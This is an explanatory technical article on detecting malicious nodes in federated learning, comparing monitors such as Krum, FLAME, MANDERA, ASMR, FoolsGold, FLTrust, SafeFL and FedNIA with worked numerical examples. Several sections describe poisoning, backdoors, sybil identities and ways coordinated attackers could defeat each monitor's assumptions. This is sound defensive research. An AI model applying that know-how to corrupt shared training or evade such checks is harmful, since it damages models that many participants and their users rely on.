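# Automated detection of malicious nodes in machine learning systems: how the monitors work and how they are governed

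## Training with many participants, and what counts as a malicious node

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, called a node, may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines the nodes' changes into the next version of the model. The coordinator never sees the data, so it cannot check directly whether a node trained honestly, and a single harmful contribution can spoil the model for everyone. Some operators therefore run a monitor, an automated component that scores the nodes and flags or excludes those it classifies as malicious.

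McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were working at Google and wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting it. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists systems in use for word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank. It also lists healthcare as a field where privacy law makes the method attractive. In open training runs, a newer arrangement, strangers contribute computing power to a shared model in return for payment.

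What a monitor can do depends a good deal on who the nodes are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two settings. In one, between 2 and 100 organisations train together, and the coordinator knows each by name and may hear from it in every round. In the other, the nodes are phones, up to ten billion of them. A phone will probably take part only once in a given task, and the coordinator has no identifier for finding it again. Such a task typically uses 50 to 5,000 phones in each of 500 to 10,000 rounds and finishes within ten days. Even 500 phones in each of 1,000 rounds send half a million updates. People cannot read through that much data, since each update contains a number for every parameter in the model, and even the small image model that McMahan and colleagues used in their tests has 1.66 million parameters.

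### One round of training

A round, in the description that Avent and colleagues give, has five steps:

1. The coordinator picks some nodes from those that qualify. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen nodes download the current model and a training program.
3. Each node runs the program on its own data and arrives at an update, the change to the model that it proposes.
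4. The coordinator collects the updates and combines them. It may drop the slowest nodes once enough others have reported.
5. The coordinator applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

For the fourth step McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average. Write w(t) for the model at the start of round t, Δₖ for the update from node k, nₖ for the number of training examples that node k holds, and n for the total number held by all the nodes in the round. Then

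w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

A node with twice as much data gets twice the weight in the average, so if all nodes hold equal amounts, the rule is the plain mean. A node usually takes many small training steps before it reports, and its update (in that case also called a pseudo-gradient) is the sum of those steps. This reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that reports after every step. However, the coordinator receives only the total change and can't see the individual steps.

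Averaging updates lets a single node distort the result. For example, if a model has one parameter and five nodes with equal amounts of data send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0, the average is 2.04. Without the fifth node it is 1.05, so that node nearly doubles the step the model takes. The distortion has no upper limit, because each further unit the fifth node adds to its update moves the average by another 0.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if the coordinator adds up the updates with fixed weights, a single node can force any result it likes, whatever the weights are.

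### Why the fifth node may differ

A malicious node deliberately departs from the agreed procedure, either to harm the model or to gain a reward it has not earned. Malice is the most obvious possible explanation for the 6.0, but there are at least three others.

A bad update may also come from a faulty node, through error or broken equipment. Avent and colleagues consider honest failures generally less damaging than attacks but "potentially more common". A bug in the software that prepares the data might invert the pixels of every image on a device. A cheap camera's software may stretch pictures to a higher resolution, or a user may tap "not relevant" by accident and mislabel an example. In a data centre, an engineer would find the inverted pixels by looking at the images. When training takes place on users' devices, the images never leave the device, and the coordinator receives only the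 update.

The node may also have done no training at all. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study this, assuming that participants receive money or the use of the finished model. A participant who lacks suitable data, worries about privacy or wants to save computing power then has a reason to send an invented update and collect the reward. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes such "rational users", who break the rules when they benefit from doing so, from obedient ones, who always follow the protocol. Sources disagree about the harm. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, says idle nodes add noise and so lower the model's accuracy, while *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* reports that training mostly converges despite them. Both can be true, depending on how many nodes are idle, and even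 when the model turns out well, the idle nodes' operators have benefited from work that only the honest nodes did. An idle node counts as malicious even if its operator doesn't intend to harm the model, because the operator deceives the other participants deliberately and gains from it.

The fifth node may instead be honest but have unusual data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample is drawn independently from the same source. Federated data are almost never IID. McMahan and colleagues point out that a phone's data reflect one person's habits, so no single user's data represent the whole population. Because non-IID data differ from node to node, honest updates differ too. Lin and colleagues simulated 100 nodes that learned to read handwritten digits. In one version, every node had a random mix of digits; in another, most nodes had images of only one digit.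 In the second version, the honest updates no longer resembled one another and the model learned more slowly. The researchers expected a single idle node to be harder to find among such varied updates, although their best detector still found a crude one.

The number 6.0 doesn't show which of the four explanations holds, and the right response depends on which one does. If the fifth node is malicious, faulty or idle, the coordinator should use 1.05. If it is a hospital whose patients have a disease that the other four rarely see, then 2.04 is the correct average, and a model trained on 1.05 will serve those patients badly. Avent and colleagues warn that methods that discard updates far from the median can mistake the "long tail" of unusual users for noise. The fifth node may also not be the one at fault, since the idle node could be the one that sent 1.1.

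### What an attacker wants

Poisoning means corrupting a shared model through false training data or altered updates. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, model poisoning takes the form of malicious updates. Avent and colleagues regard data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since false data harm the shared model only through the update the node sends.

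For a monitor, the aim of an attack matters more than its route. Some attackers want to cause general damage, so that the model performs badly on everything or never finishes learning. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers while the model otherwise works normally. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carries a particular sticker. General damage eventually shows in the model's test results, but a backdoor may not, because overall accuracy stays high. Avent and colleagues note that defences against general damage often fail against backdoors for the same reason. They also describe a continuum between the two aims, which includes degrading the model for all but a small group of users. A third aim, that of the idle node, is to collect a reward without earning it.

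Where anyone can join and leave at will, one attacker can pursue any of these aims under many false identities. Researchers call this a sybil attack. Suppose three of the five nodes belong to the same attacker and all send 6.0, while the other two send 1.0 and 1.1. The honest nodes are now the minority, so a monitor that flags the minority will flag them instead of the attacker's nodes. If the system pays per node, the attacker is also paid three times. Excluding one of the false identities achieves little if the attacker can easily register another.

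### Naming a node, or only limiting its influence

A coordinator can protect the model without identifying which nodes sent bad updates. Robust aggregation combines the updates so that a few bad ones have limited influence. The simplest example is taking the median, which is 1.1 for the five updates. If the fifth node sent 6,000 instead of 6.0, the average would jump above 1,200, but the median would still be 1.1. As Blanchard and colleagues observe, the median always lies between values that honest nodes proposed, so long as fewer than half of the values are bad. The problem is harder with millions of parameters, and the guarantees for more elaborate rules depend on assumptions about the data. According to Avent and colleagues, federated learning often doesn't meet these assumptions. They cite one test in which several of these rules did little against poisoned updates.

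Detection goes further and identifies the node. This can improve the model only slightly in a single round: the coordinator gets 1.05 with a correct identification and 1.1 with the median, which identifies no one. Operators usually want to identify the node for other reasons. A hospital can repair a miscalibrated scanner only if somebody tells it about the problem. It is better to remove a node that attacks in every round than to outvote it each time. Lin and colleagues built their detector so that the coordinator could withhold the finished model and the payment from idle nodes, which a median cannot do. Where organisations train together under a contract, the others may also want to hold the offender responsible. All of these uses depend on identifying the right node, since wrongly excluding the hospital with the rare disease would itself do harm.

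Identifying nodes also reduces privacy. McMahan and colleagues saw an advantage in averaging because the coordinator doesn't need to know where an update came from, so phones could send theirs through an anonymising network. Keeping a record of each node removes that advantage. Robust aggregation can work without such a record, so it suits phones better, while detection suits organisations and paid participants, whose identities are already known.

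The problem predates machine learning. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a group of Byzantine generals around a fortress who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors and tell different colleagues different things. Without signed messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. Engineers now call any component that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine". Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and unevenly distributed data among the practical causes, so a Byzantine node need not be malicious. In shared training, the coordinator also needs to know whether a node's answer is right, and consistency does not establish that. If a node sends 6.0 to everybody, its messages are consistent, but 6.0 may still be wrong. Having all nodes repeat the same computation would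 settle the question, but would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. Auror, one of the first detectors for shared training, appeared in 2016; Zhang and colleagues class it as basic outlier detection. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, scores every node as a detector would, by how far its update lies from its nearest neighbours. However, it uses the scores only to choose one update to apply, and does not label any node malicious. Research on Krum continues, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) examines its extension, MultiKrum.

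For a monitor that names nodes, the false positive rate is the share of honest nodes it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious nodes it misses. Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are malicious, and it can be low even when both error rates are low. Suppose a system has 1,000 honest nodes and 10 malicious ones, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 malicious nodes and 50 honest ones, so its precision is 9 out of 59, or about 15 per cent. These figures also depend on how the evaluator classifies faulty nodes. The hospital with the miscalibrated scanner intends no harm, so flagging it is a false positive if the operator wants to find attackers, but a correct detection if the operator wants to find broken equipment.

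## Scoring a node by comparing its update with the others

To decide whether to flag a node, many monitors score how suspicious its update is by measuring how well it agrees with the other updates from that round. The coordinator has no correct update to check against, but if most of the updates come from honest nodes, together they give a rough idea of what an honest update looks like.

### Length, direction and signs

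It helps to picture an update, with its one number per parameter, as an arrow from the current model to the model that the node proposes. The arrow's length shows how far the node wants to move the model. For an update a with entries a₁ to a_d, the length is

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + a_d²)

The usual measure for comparing the directions of two updates is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

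The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 although their lengths are 5 and 10, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but a similarity of 0. Some methods use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

A monitor can also compare only the signs of the entries, which show whether an update would raise or lower each parameter. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same sign for the first parameter and opposite signs for the second. This comparison ignores size, so an enormous entry counts no more than a tiny one.

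Each of these measures misses something. In the earlier example, five nodes sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0 for a model with a single parameter. All five numbers are positive, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 1 and the signs agree too. Only its length sets the fifth update apart. The ordinary distance between two arrow tips responds to both length and direction, because

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 · ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ · cos(a, b)

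### Krum's score

Krum, the 2017 method of Blanchard and colleagues, uses this distance. Write n for the number of nodes and f for the number that the operator assumes to be malicious. For each node, the monitor finds the n − f − 2 updates nearest to the node's own and adds up the squared distances to them. A low score means that the node has close neighbours. With five nodes and f = 1, the two nearest updates count:

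| Update | Two nearest updates | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 23.04 + 24.01 | 47.05 |

The fifth node's score is more than 900 times the next highest. Krum applies the update with the lowest score, choosing the lower-numbered node if there is a tie, so here the model moves by 1.0.

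If each score were the sum of the distances to all the other updates, an outlier could influence the choice even when it lost. The scores here would be 25.06, 24.07, 26.15, 23.18 and 98.06, and 1.2 would win only because it is the honest update closest to 6.0. Blanchard and colleagues show that such a rule withstands one malicious node but not two that work together. They also considered examining every possible group of n − f updates and keeping the tightest one. This is more robust, but with 100 nodes and f = 10 there are about 17 trillion groups to examine.

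Krum needs n to be greater than 2f + 2, so f = 1 requires at least five nodes and f = 2 at least seven. Up to f of the n − f − 2 neighbours in a score may be malicious, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. If that number is zero, a score may depend on malicious nodes alone. For example, if an operator set f = 2 with only five nodes, each score would count a single neighbour. Two malicious nodes that both sent 6.0 would then each score 0, the best possible score.

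When n is large enough, Krum can still choose a malicious node's update, but only if its score is at least as good as every honest node's, which keeps the update near the honest ones. From this Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice improves the model on average. The proof assumes that honest updates all come from the same distribution and lie close together. Their typical distance from the true update (the one computed from all the data), multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, must be smaller than the length of the true update. With five nodes and f = 1, the factor is about 4.2. The honest updates in the example typically differ from their mean of 1.05 by about 0.11, so they easily satisfy the condition. With 100 nodes and f = 10, the factor is about 21, and honest updates may deviate by only about 5 per cent of the true update's length. Nodes can reduce the deviation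 by computing each update from more examples. Near the end of training, however, the true update shrinks towards zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Later work relaxed the condition on n. A modified version in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) needs only n > 2f. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a guarantee for a variant that ignores the f furthest updates instead of the f + 1 furthest.

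Krum also wastes data, since it learns from only one node per round. MultiKrum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = n − f, it leaves out the f nodes with the highest scores, much as a monitor would if it excluded f nodes in every round, and in the example it gives 1.05. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved that a slightly changed MultiKrum is robust, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) added limits on how far MultiKrum's result can be from the honest average. The 2026 paper rates a rule by the largest possible value of the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the spread of the honest updates. For 100 nodes with f = 10, the paper's formulas limit this ratio to about 2.6 for MultiKrum and 6.6 for Krum, and no rule can guarantee a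 ratio below 0.125.

Both methods require the operator to choose f, the assumed number of malicious nodes, but in practice nobody knows that number. If f is too low, bad updates get through, and if it is too high, MultiKrum discards honest updates in every round.

### Sorting nodes into groups

Clustering avoids this choice. The monitor sorts the updates into groups of similar ones and treats the nodes outside the main group as suspects. An early example is Auror, which Shen, Tople and Saxena proposed in *AUROR* in 2016. Nodes submit masked features in place of their data, and Auror splits the nodes' values for each feature into two groups. It keeps the features on which the groups lie far apart and flags for exclusion the nodes that repeatedly fall into the smaller group. The attacks in *AUROR* had a success rate of 99 per cent on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, which showed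 the need for a defence. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, simple attacks that Krum counters effectively still do noticeable harm to a system that relies on Auror.

*FLAME* (2021) combines clustering with a limit on length, and its target is backdoors. The coordinator takes in the models that the nodes send back and proceeds in four steps:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of models.
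2. It clusters the models by these distances and admits only those in the accepted group.
3. It finds the median length of all the updates and shortens any longer update to that length.
4. It averages the admitted models and adds random noise in proportion to the median length.

FLAME outputs a new shared model and a list of the nodes that the clustering rejected. The third step matters when the direction of the updates doesn't distinguish a malicious node from the others. Suppose the five nodes start from a model whose single parameter is 0. All five updates point the same way, so the clustering has no basis for rejecting any of them. But the median length is 1.1, so FLAME shortens the updates of 6.0 and 1.2 to 1.1. The average before noise is then 1.04, close to the honest average of 1.05, although FLAME has not identified the fifth node as malicious.

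Clustering is still in use. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) compresses each update to the five combinations of entries that vary most between nodes, then clusters the results. In a small test, 20 nodes trained a model to read handwritten digits over three rounds. With 48 per cent of the nodes malicious, the model reached 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.4 per cent under plain averaging. With 30 per cent malicious, the gain was less than half a percentage point. *SecureFed* also tests each update on separate data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the clustering.

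### Ranks instead of values

Distances have a further weakness in large models, because a few parameters with large updates can dominate them and easily hide differences in the others. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found in *MANDERA* that the entries of updates in real training runs ranged in scale from 10⁻⁴ to 10³.

Their method, MANDERA, therefore replaces values with ranks. Its input is a table of one round's updates, with a row for each node and a column for each parameter. The monitor works through the table as follows:

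1. In each column it ranks the nodes from the highest value to the lowest.
2. For each node it computes the mean of its ranks and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary.
3. It sorts the nodes into two clusters by these two numbers.
4. It labels the larger cluster honest and the smaller one malicious.

The coordinator then averages only the updates from the larger cluster. On any one parameter, 6.0 and 6,000 would receive the same rank, so MANDERA relies on the pattern of ranks over thousands of parameters. The second step needs both the mean and the standard deviation of each node's ranks, because nodes with very different patterns can have the same mean. With five nodes, for example, a node that ranks first on half of the parameters and last on the other half has a mean rank of 3, the same as a node that always ranks third. The standard deviation is 2 for the first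 node and 0 for the second.

Zhu and colleagues tested MANDERA with 100 nodes, 5 to 30 of them malicious, that learned to read handwritten digits. They used four kinds of attack, all meant to cause general damage. With MANDERA, the final models were 98.35 to 98.51 per cent accurate, about the same as the 98.45 per cent reached without any attack. Under three of the four attacks, models trained with Krum were only 96.35 to 97.07 per cent accurate, even though the researchers had given Krum the true number of malicious nodes. Part of this gap probably arises because Krum uses only one node's update per round, which has little to do with detection. MANDERA found nearly all the malicious nodes but also flagged some honest ones, mainly when few nodes were malicious and the attack was weak.

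The mathematical guarantee behind MANDERA assumes IID data. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on non-IID data by giving each node digits from about five writers, and accuracy stayed between 97.64 and 98.23 per cent. This is encouraging, but differences in handwriting are fairly mild. They did not test data as uneven as that in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where most nodes had images of only one digit.

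### Support from other nodes

Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, look only at angles. They say that one node "supports" another when their updates point in similar directions, and they expect bad updates to lack support. ASMR takes the parameters of the nodes' trained models as its input, scales each model to length 1 and computes the cosine distance between every pair. Two formulas turn these distances into a score for node p:

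density(p) = 1 / (average distance from p to the other nodes)

outlier factor(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over all other nodes o

Suppose four nodes are at a distance of 0.1 from one another and the fifth is at 0.9 from each of them. The average distance is 0.3 for each of the four and 0.9 for the fifth, so their densities are about 3.33 and 1.11. The outlier factor is 0.83 for each of the four and 3.0 for the fifth. ASMR sorts the nodes by outlier factor, finds the largest gap between consecutive values and excludes every node above that gap.

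The researchers tested this on images of human colorectal tissue. Ten nodes trained for twelve rounds to recognise nine types of tissue, and three sent bad updates. Some bad nodes were malicious, and others were faulty, with images spoiled by defects such as grease spots. When all the bad nodes had the same problem, ASMR found every one and almost never excluded an honest node. When the researchers mixed the problems, ASMR found 95.6 per cent of the bad nodes. In that test MultiKrum, which they had set to exclude exactly three nodes, produced a slightly more accurate model (92.8 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for ASMR).

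The order changed when Konstantin and colleagues let the number of bad updates vary. They now used four bad nodes, each of which misbehaved in a given round with a probability of 75 per cent. The average was still three bad updates per round, but about 32 per cent of rounds would have four, and MultiKrum still excluded only three, so one would get through. Under the most destructive attack, MultiKrum's model ended at 13.8 per cent accuracy, while ASMR's reached 93.1 per cent. This is good evidence that a fixed f is dangerous, but weaker evidence for ASMR itself, since the test used ten nodes with similar data. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that researchers tend to evaluate each defence in isolation and against few attacks.

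ASMR also can't distinguish a malicious node from a faulty one, because an outlier factor doesn't measure intent. Like MANDERA, it can flag nodes in a round where every node is honest, unless the operator adds a threshold below which the monitor flags nobody. This happens because almost any set of numbers can be split into two clusters and has a largest gap.

### The honest majority

All these methods need some form of agreement among honest nodes, and most need honest nodes to be in the majority. MANDERA makes this assumption explicit by labelling the larger cluster honest, while Krum requires n > 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning* includes a proof that every robust rule requires n > 2f. For example, if two of four nodes send 1.0 and the other two send 6.0, the coordinator can't tell from the updates alone which pair to trust.

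ASMR requires honest nodes to agree with one another more than bad nodes do, rather than requiring most nodes to be honest. Konstantin and colleagues expect it to work even if most nodes are bad, provided that the bad ones act independently. They did not test this, as at most four of their ten nodes were bad. An attacker who controls several nodes could break the requirement by coordinating them.

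Trusting the majority also fails in a sybil attack if most of the nodes belong to the attacker.

### When similarity is the warning sign

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which addresses this situation by reversing the assumption. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), whose method builds on FoolsGold, states that false identities pursuing one goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest nodes. Honest nodes have different data, so their updates should differ.

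FoolsGold computes the cosine similarity between every pair of nodes' updates. It gives each node a score near 0 if another node's update closely resembles its own and near 1 if none does, and the coordinator reduces the influence of nodes with low scores. The operator does not need to estimate how many identities are false. In the original tests, the method worked even when false identities outnumbered honest nodes, which no method that trusts the majority could achieve.

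Consider a model with three parameters and five nodes. Nodes A, B and C each send (1, 0, 0), node D sends (0, 1, 0) and node E sends (0, 0, 1). Krum with f = 1 adds up the squared distances to the two nearest updates. A, B and C score 0, while D and E score 4, so D and E look suspicious. A simplified FoolsGold score is 1 minus the node's highest similarity to any other. On that measure A, B and C score 0, which now counts against them, and D and E score 1:

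| Node | Update | Krum's score | Simplified FoolsGold score | Suspect under Krum | Suspect under FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | yes | no |
| E | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 | yes | no |

The updates alone don't show which verdict is correct, so the operator has to decide from what is known about the nodes. FoolsGold is right if A, B and C are three identities of one attacker, but if they are three hospitals with similar patients, it penalises them for sending similar updates. Its assumption is more plausible where new identities are easy to create and honest nodes' data vary widely. Among ten hospitals under contract, where a fake participant would be hard to add, it makes more sense to trust the majority, at least if their patients are broadly similar. Neither assumption suits a group in which some honest nodes are nearly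 identical and others are unusual.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Krum, FLAME, ASMR and FoolsGold all compare every node's update with every other node's. For n nodes, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per round, which is 4,950 for 100 nodes and 499,500 for 1,000. A round with 5,000 phones would need about 12.5 million. Each comparison uses every parameter, so comparing 1,000 nodes takes roughly 830 billion multiplications per round for McMahan and colleagues' small image model, which has 1.66 million parameters.

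Zhu and colleagues timed several methods on 100 nodes, using one processor core and a graphics card. Krum took 1,352 milliseconds per round. If its running time is proportional to the number of pairs of nodes, 1,000 nodes would take more than two minutes. MANDERA, which sorts each column instead of comparing pairs, took 643 milliseconds. Robust aggregation was much faster. The median took about 10 milliseconds, and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, took 4.

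Memory is a second limit, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* points out for FoolsGold. The coordinator has to keep the updates until it has compared them, whereas for a plain average it can add each one to a running total and delete it. At four bytes per number, 1,000 updates take up 6.6 gigabytes for the small image model and would take up four terabytes for a model with a billion parameters.

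## Scoring a node by testing its update and by its record over time

Comparing updates with one another does not always show which nodes are malicious. When nodes A, B and C sent (1, 0, 0) while D sent (0, 1, 0) and E sent (0, 0, 1), Krum and FoolsGold gave opposite results, and nothing in the updates showed which was right. To decide, a monitor needs evidence from outside the round. It can use data to test each update, or it can check whether each node's behaviour is consistent with its own past.

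### A reference update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the coordinator a small dataset of its own, the root dataset. About 100 examples are enough, but they must be free of poisoning. In every round the coordinator trains on them just as a node trains on its data, starting from the same shared model, and obtains a reference update g₀. The trust score of node i, which sent the update gᵢ, is

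TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

If the cosine similarity is 0.8, the trust score is 0.8. If it is −0.3, the trust score is 0 and the coordinator ignores the update in that round.

The cut-off at zero matters because the scores serve as weights in an average. Suppose that only these two nodes took part. Without the cut-off, their weights would be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, so the coordinator would subtract the second node's update and apply too much of the first. With the cut-off, the first node has all the weight. The coordinator also rescales each update to the length of the reference update, which gives

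combined update = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

In the one-parameter example, the nodes sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 6.0. If the reference update is 1.0, all five get a trust score of 1, and rescaling changes every update to 1.0. This removes the fifth node's excess influence, but its score is the same as the other nodes' scores and so doesn't flag it as suspicious. Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues accept this because they expect short updates to come mostly from honest nodes.

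The root dataset determines which of nodes A to E score well. If the reference update is (0, 1, 1), D and E score 0.71 and the other three score 0. If it is (1, 0, 0), A, B and C score 1 and the other two score 0. The number of nodes on each side doesn't affect the scores, so the method doesn't need an honest majority. Cao and colleagues used FLTrust to train a model to read handwritten digits while 60 per cent of the nodes were malicious and worked together. The model's error rate was 4 per cent, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. FLTrust also needs little computation for large groups, since 1,000 nodes require 1,000 comparisons per round instead of 499,500.

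The researchers also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible one, however many nodes are malicious. The proof is of limited use for neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence for FLTrust. The proof assumes that the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, has a bowl shape with one lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. The bound also grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only slowly as the root dataset gets larger. For McMahan and colleagues' small image model and 100 root examples, one factor in the bound is about 240.

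### The need for reference data

FLTrust's main drawback is that the coordinator needs clean data that resemble the nodes' data. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the two datasets don't differ too much. They suggest collecting the examples by hand, and mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard for this purpose. For a model that recognizes digits, a company could pay people to label some images.

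This test can wrongly exclude an honest hospital whose patients differ from those in the root dataset. Suppose that E is the hospital whose patients have a rare disease and that the root dataset contains no such patients. The reference update might then be (1, 1, 0). A, B, C and D would each score 0.71 and E would score 0, so the coordinator would ignore E for as long as its updates kept pointing in the same direction. A majority-based monitor makes the same mistake with nodes that are unlike the majority. Whoever chooses the root dataset therefore has a good deal of power over which nodes' updates are used.

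Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, build a reference model from a public dataset and use a second model, the auditor, to detect malicious updates. They tested this on heart recordings and on recognizing physical activities. Using a public dataset saves the work of collecting examples, but a suitable one has to exist. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, list twelve defences, including their own, and half of the twelve require additional data.

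### Making test data from the training history

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider FLTrust's requirement unrealistic, because the nodes' data never leave the nodes and the coordinator can't know what they look like. In their method, SafeFL, the coordinator makes its own test data from the early history of the shared model. The synthetic examples don't have to resemble the real ones. It is enough that honest and malicious models perform differently on them. SafeFL works as follows:

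1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the coordinator sorts the nodes' models into clusters, combines only the models in the largest cluster and saves each resulting shared model.
2. It sets up 100 synthetic examples with labels.
3. It picks one of the saved models at random, trains it on the synthetic examples for 15 steps and measures the distance between the result and the model it saved 15 rounds later.
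4. It changes the examples and their labels slightly so as to reduce this distance, then goes back to step 3. It does this 5,000 to 10,000 times.
5. In each later round, it runs every node's model on the finished examples and records the loss.
6. It groups the nodes by their losses and leaves the suspicious ones out of the average.

In the third and fourth steps, the coordinator is looking for examples that minimise

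‖ŵ − w(α + 15)‖²

where w(α + 15) is the later saved model and ŵ is the model that it reaches by training w(α) on the synthetic examples. If the examples can move a model along the same path as the real data did, they must contain some of what the real data taught it. The number of examples matters. Under one mixed attack, the better variant of SafeFL classified 72 per cent of the nodes correctly with 10 synthetic examples and 98 per cent with 150.

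The two variants differ in the last step. The first flags every node whose loss is above the median. If the nodes all have different losses, this flags about half of them, whether or not any are malicious. For example, if six honest nodes have losses of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55, the median is 0.525 and the monitor flags the last three, even though their models are almost as good as the others. If 30 of 100 nodes are malicious and the test ranks all of them worst, the rule still flags 50 nodes, of which 20 are honest. In this best case, its precision is 60 per cent and its false positive rate is 29 per cent. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this variant flags half the nodes in every round, so it is hard to see how their results table can show it classifying 92 to 99 per cent of the nodes correctly when none is malicious.

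The second variant clusters the losses without fixing the number of clusters in advance, then keeps the largest cluster. The six losses above can all fall into one cluster, and then the monitor flags no nodes. If a seventh node has a loss of 2.1, it falls outside the cluster and the monitor flags only that node.

Dou and colleagues found clearly higher losses for malicious models under all six of their main attacks. Four of these attacks planted backdoors, which a loss test might be expected to miss because a model with a backdoor works normally on most inputs. The researchers show these losses only for round 750, so it is less certain that the gap is as wide throughout training.

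### If the early rounds are already corrupted

SafeFL's later steps depend on the models that the coordinator saves in the first step. If malicious nodes make up the largest cluster in the early rounds, they shape the saved models, and the synthetic examples will reproduce the path that the attacker wanted. Honest models may then have higher losses on those examples than malicious ones. The mistake would last because the coordinator builds the examples only once, and the training runs in these tests took 1,000 to 2,000 rounds. Malicious nodes could form the largest cluster even when most nodes are honest, if the honest nodes' data varied so much that their models did not form one large cluster. SafeFL does not need clean data, but it assumes that most nodes are honest at the start and resemble one another.

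SafeFL's accuracy depends on its first step, the clustering method it uses in the early rounds. When the researchers replaced only that method, the share of nodes that SafeFL classified correctly fell from between 95 and 100 per cent, depending on the attack, to between 72 and 83 per cent. Since 30 per cent of the nodes were malicious, a monitor that flagged none would have classified 70 per cent correctly.

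With the original clustering, SafeFL withstood attackers who were active from the first round. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the second variant classified at least 95 per cent of the nodes correctly when up to 40 per cent of them were malicious. Dou and colleagues did not test higher shares because they consider them impractical for an attacker. That assumption seems reasonable for a large population of phones, but less so for an open network where one person can register many nodes.

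SafeFL also needs up to 22.4 gigabytes of extra storage. Dou and colleagues warn that keeping so many shared models may expose information about the nodes' data.

### Looking inside the models

The monitor in *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) uses random noise instead of realistic test data. It feeds 100 noise inputs into each node's model and into the current shared model. Noise has no correct label, so the monitor cannot measure loss. Instead, it records the activations, the numbers that the neurons in each layer produce, and averages them over the 100 inputs.

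It then trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to restore it, on the activations of the shared model. An autoencoder restores familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. When the monitor passes a node's activations through it, a large error suggests that the node's model works differently inside. The threshold is

τ = mean error + λ · standard deviation of the errors

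where the operator chooses λ. The monitor should discard the nodes above τ. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would discard the normal nodes.) If nine nodes have an error of 1, one has an error of 5 and λ is 2, then τ is 3.8 and the monitor flags the tenth node.

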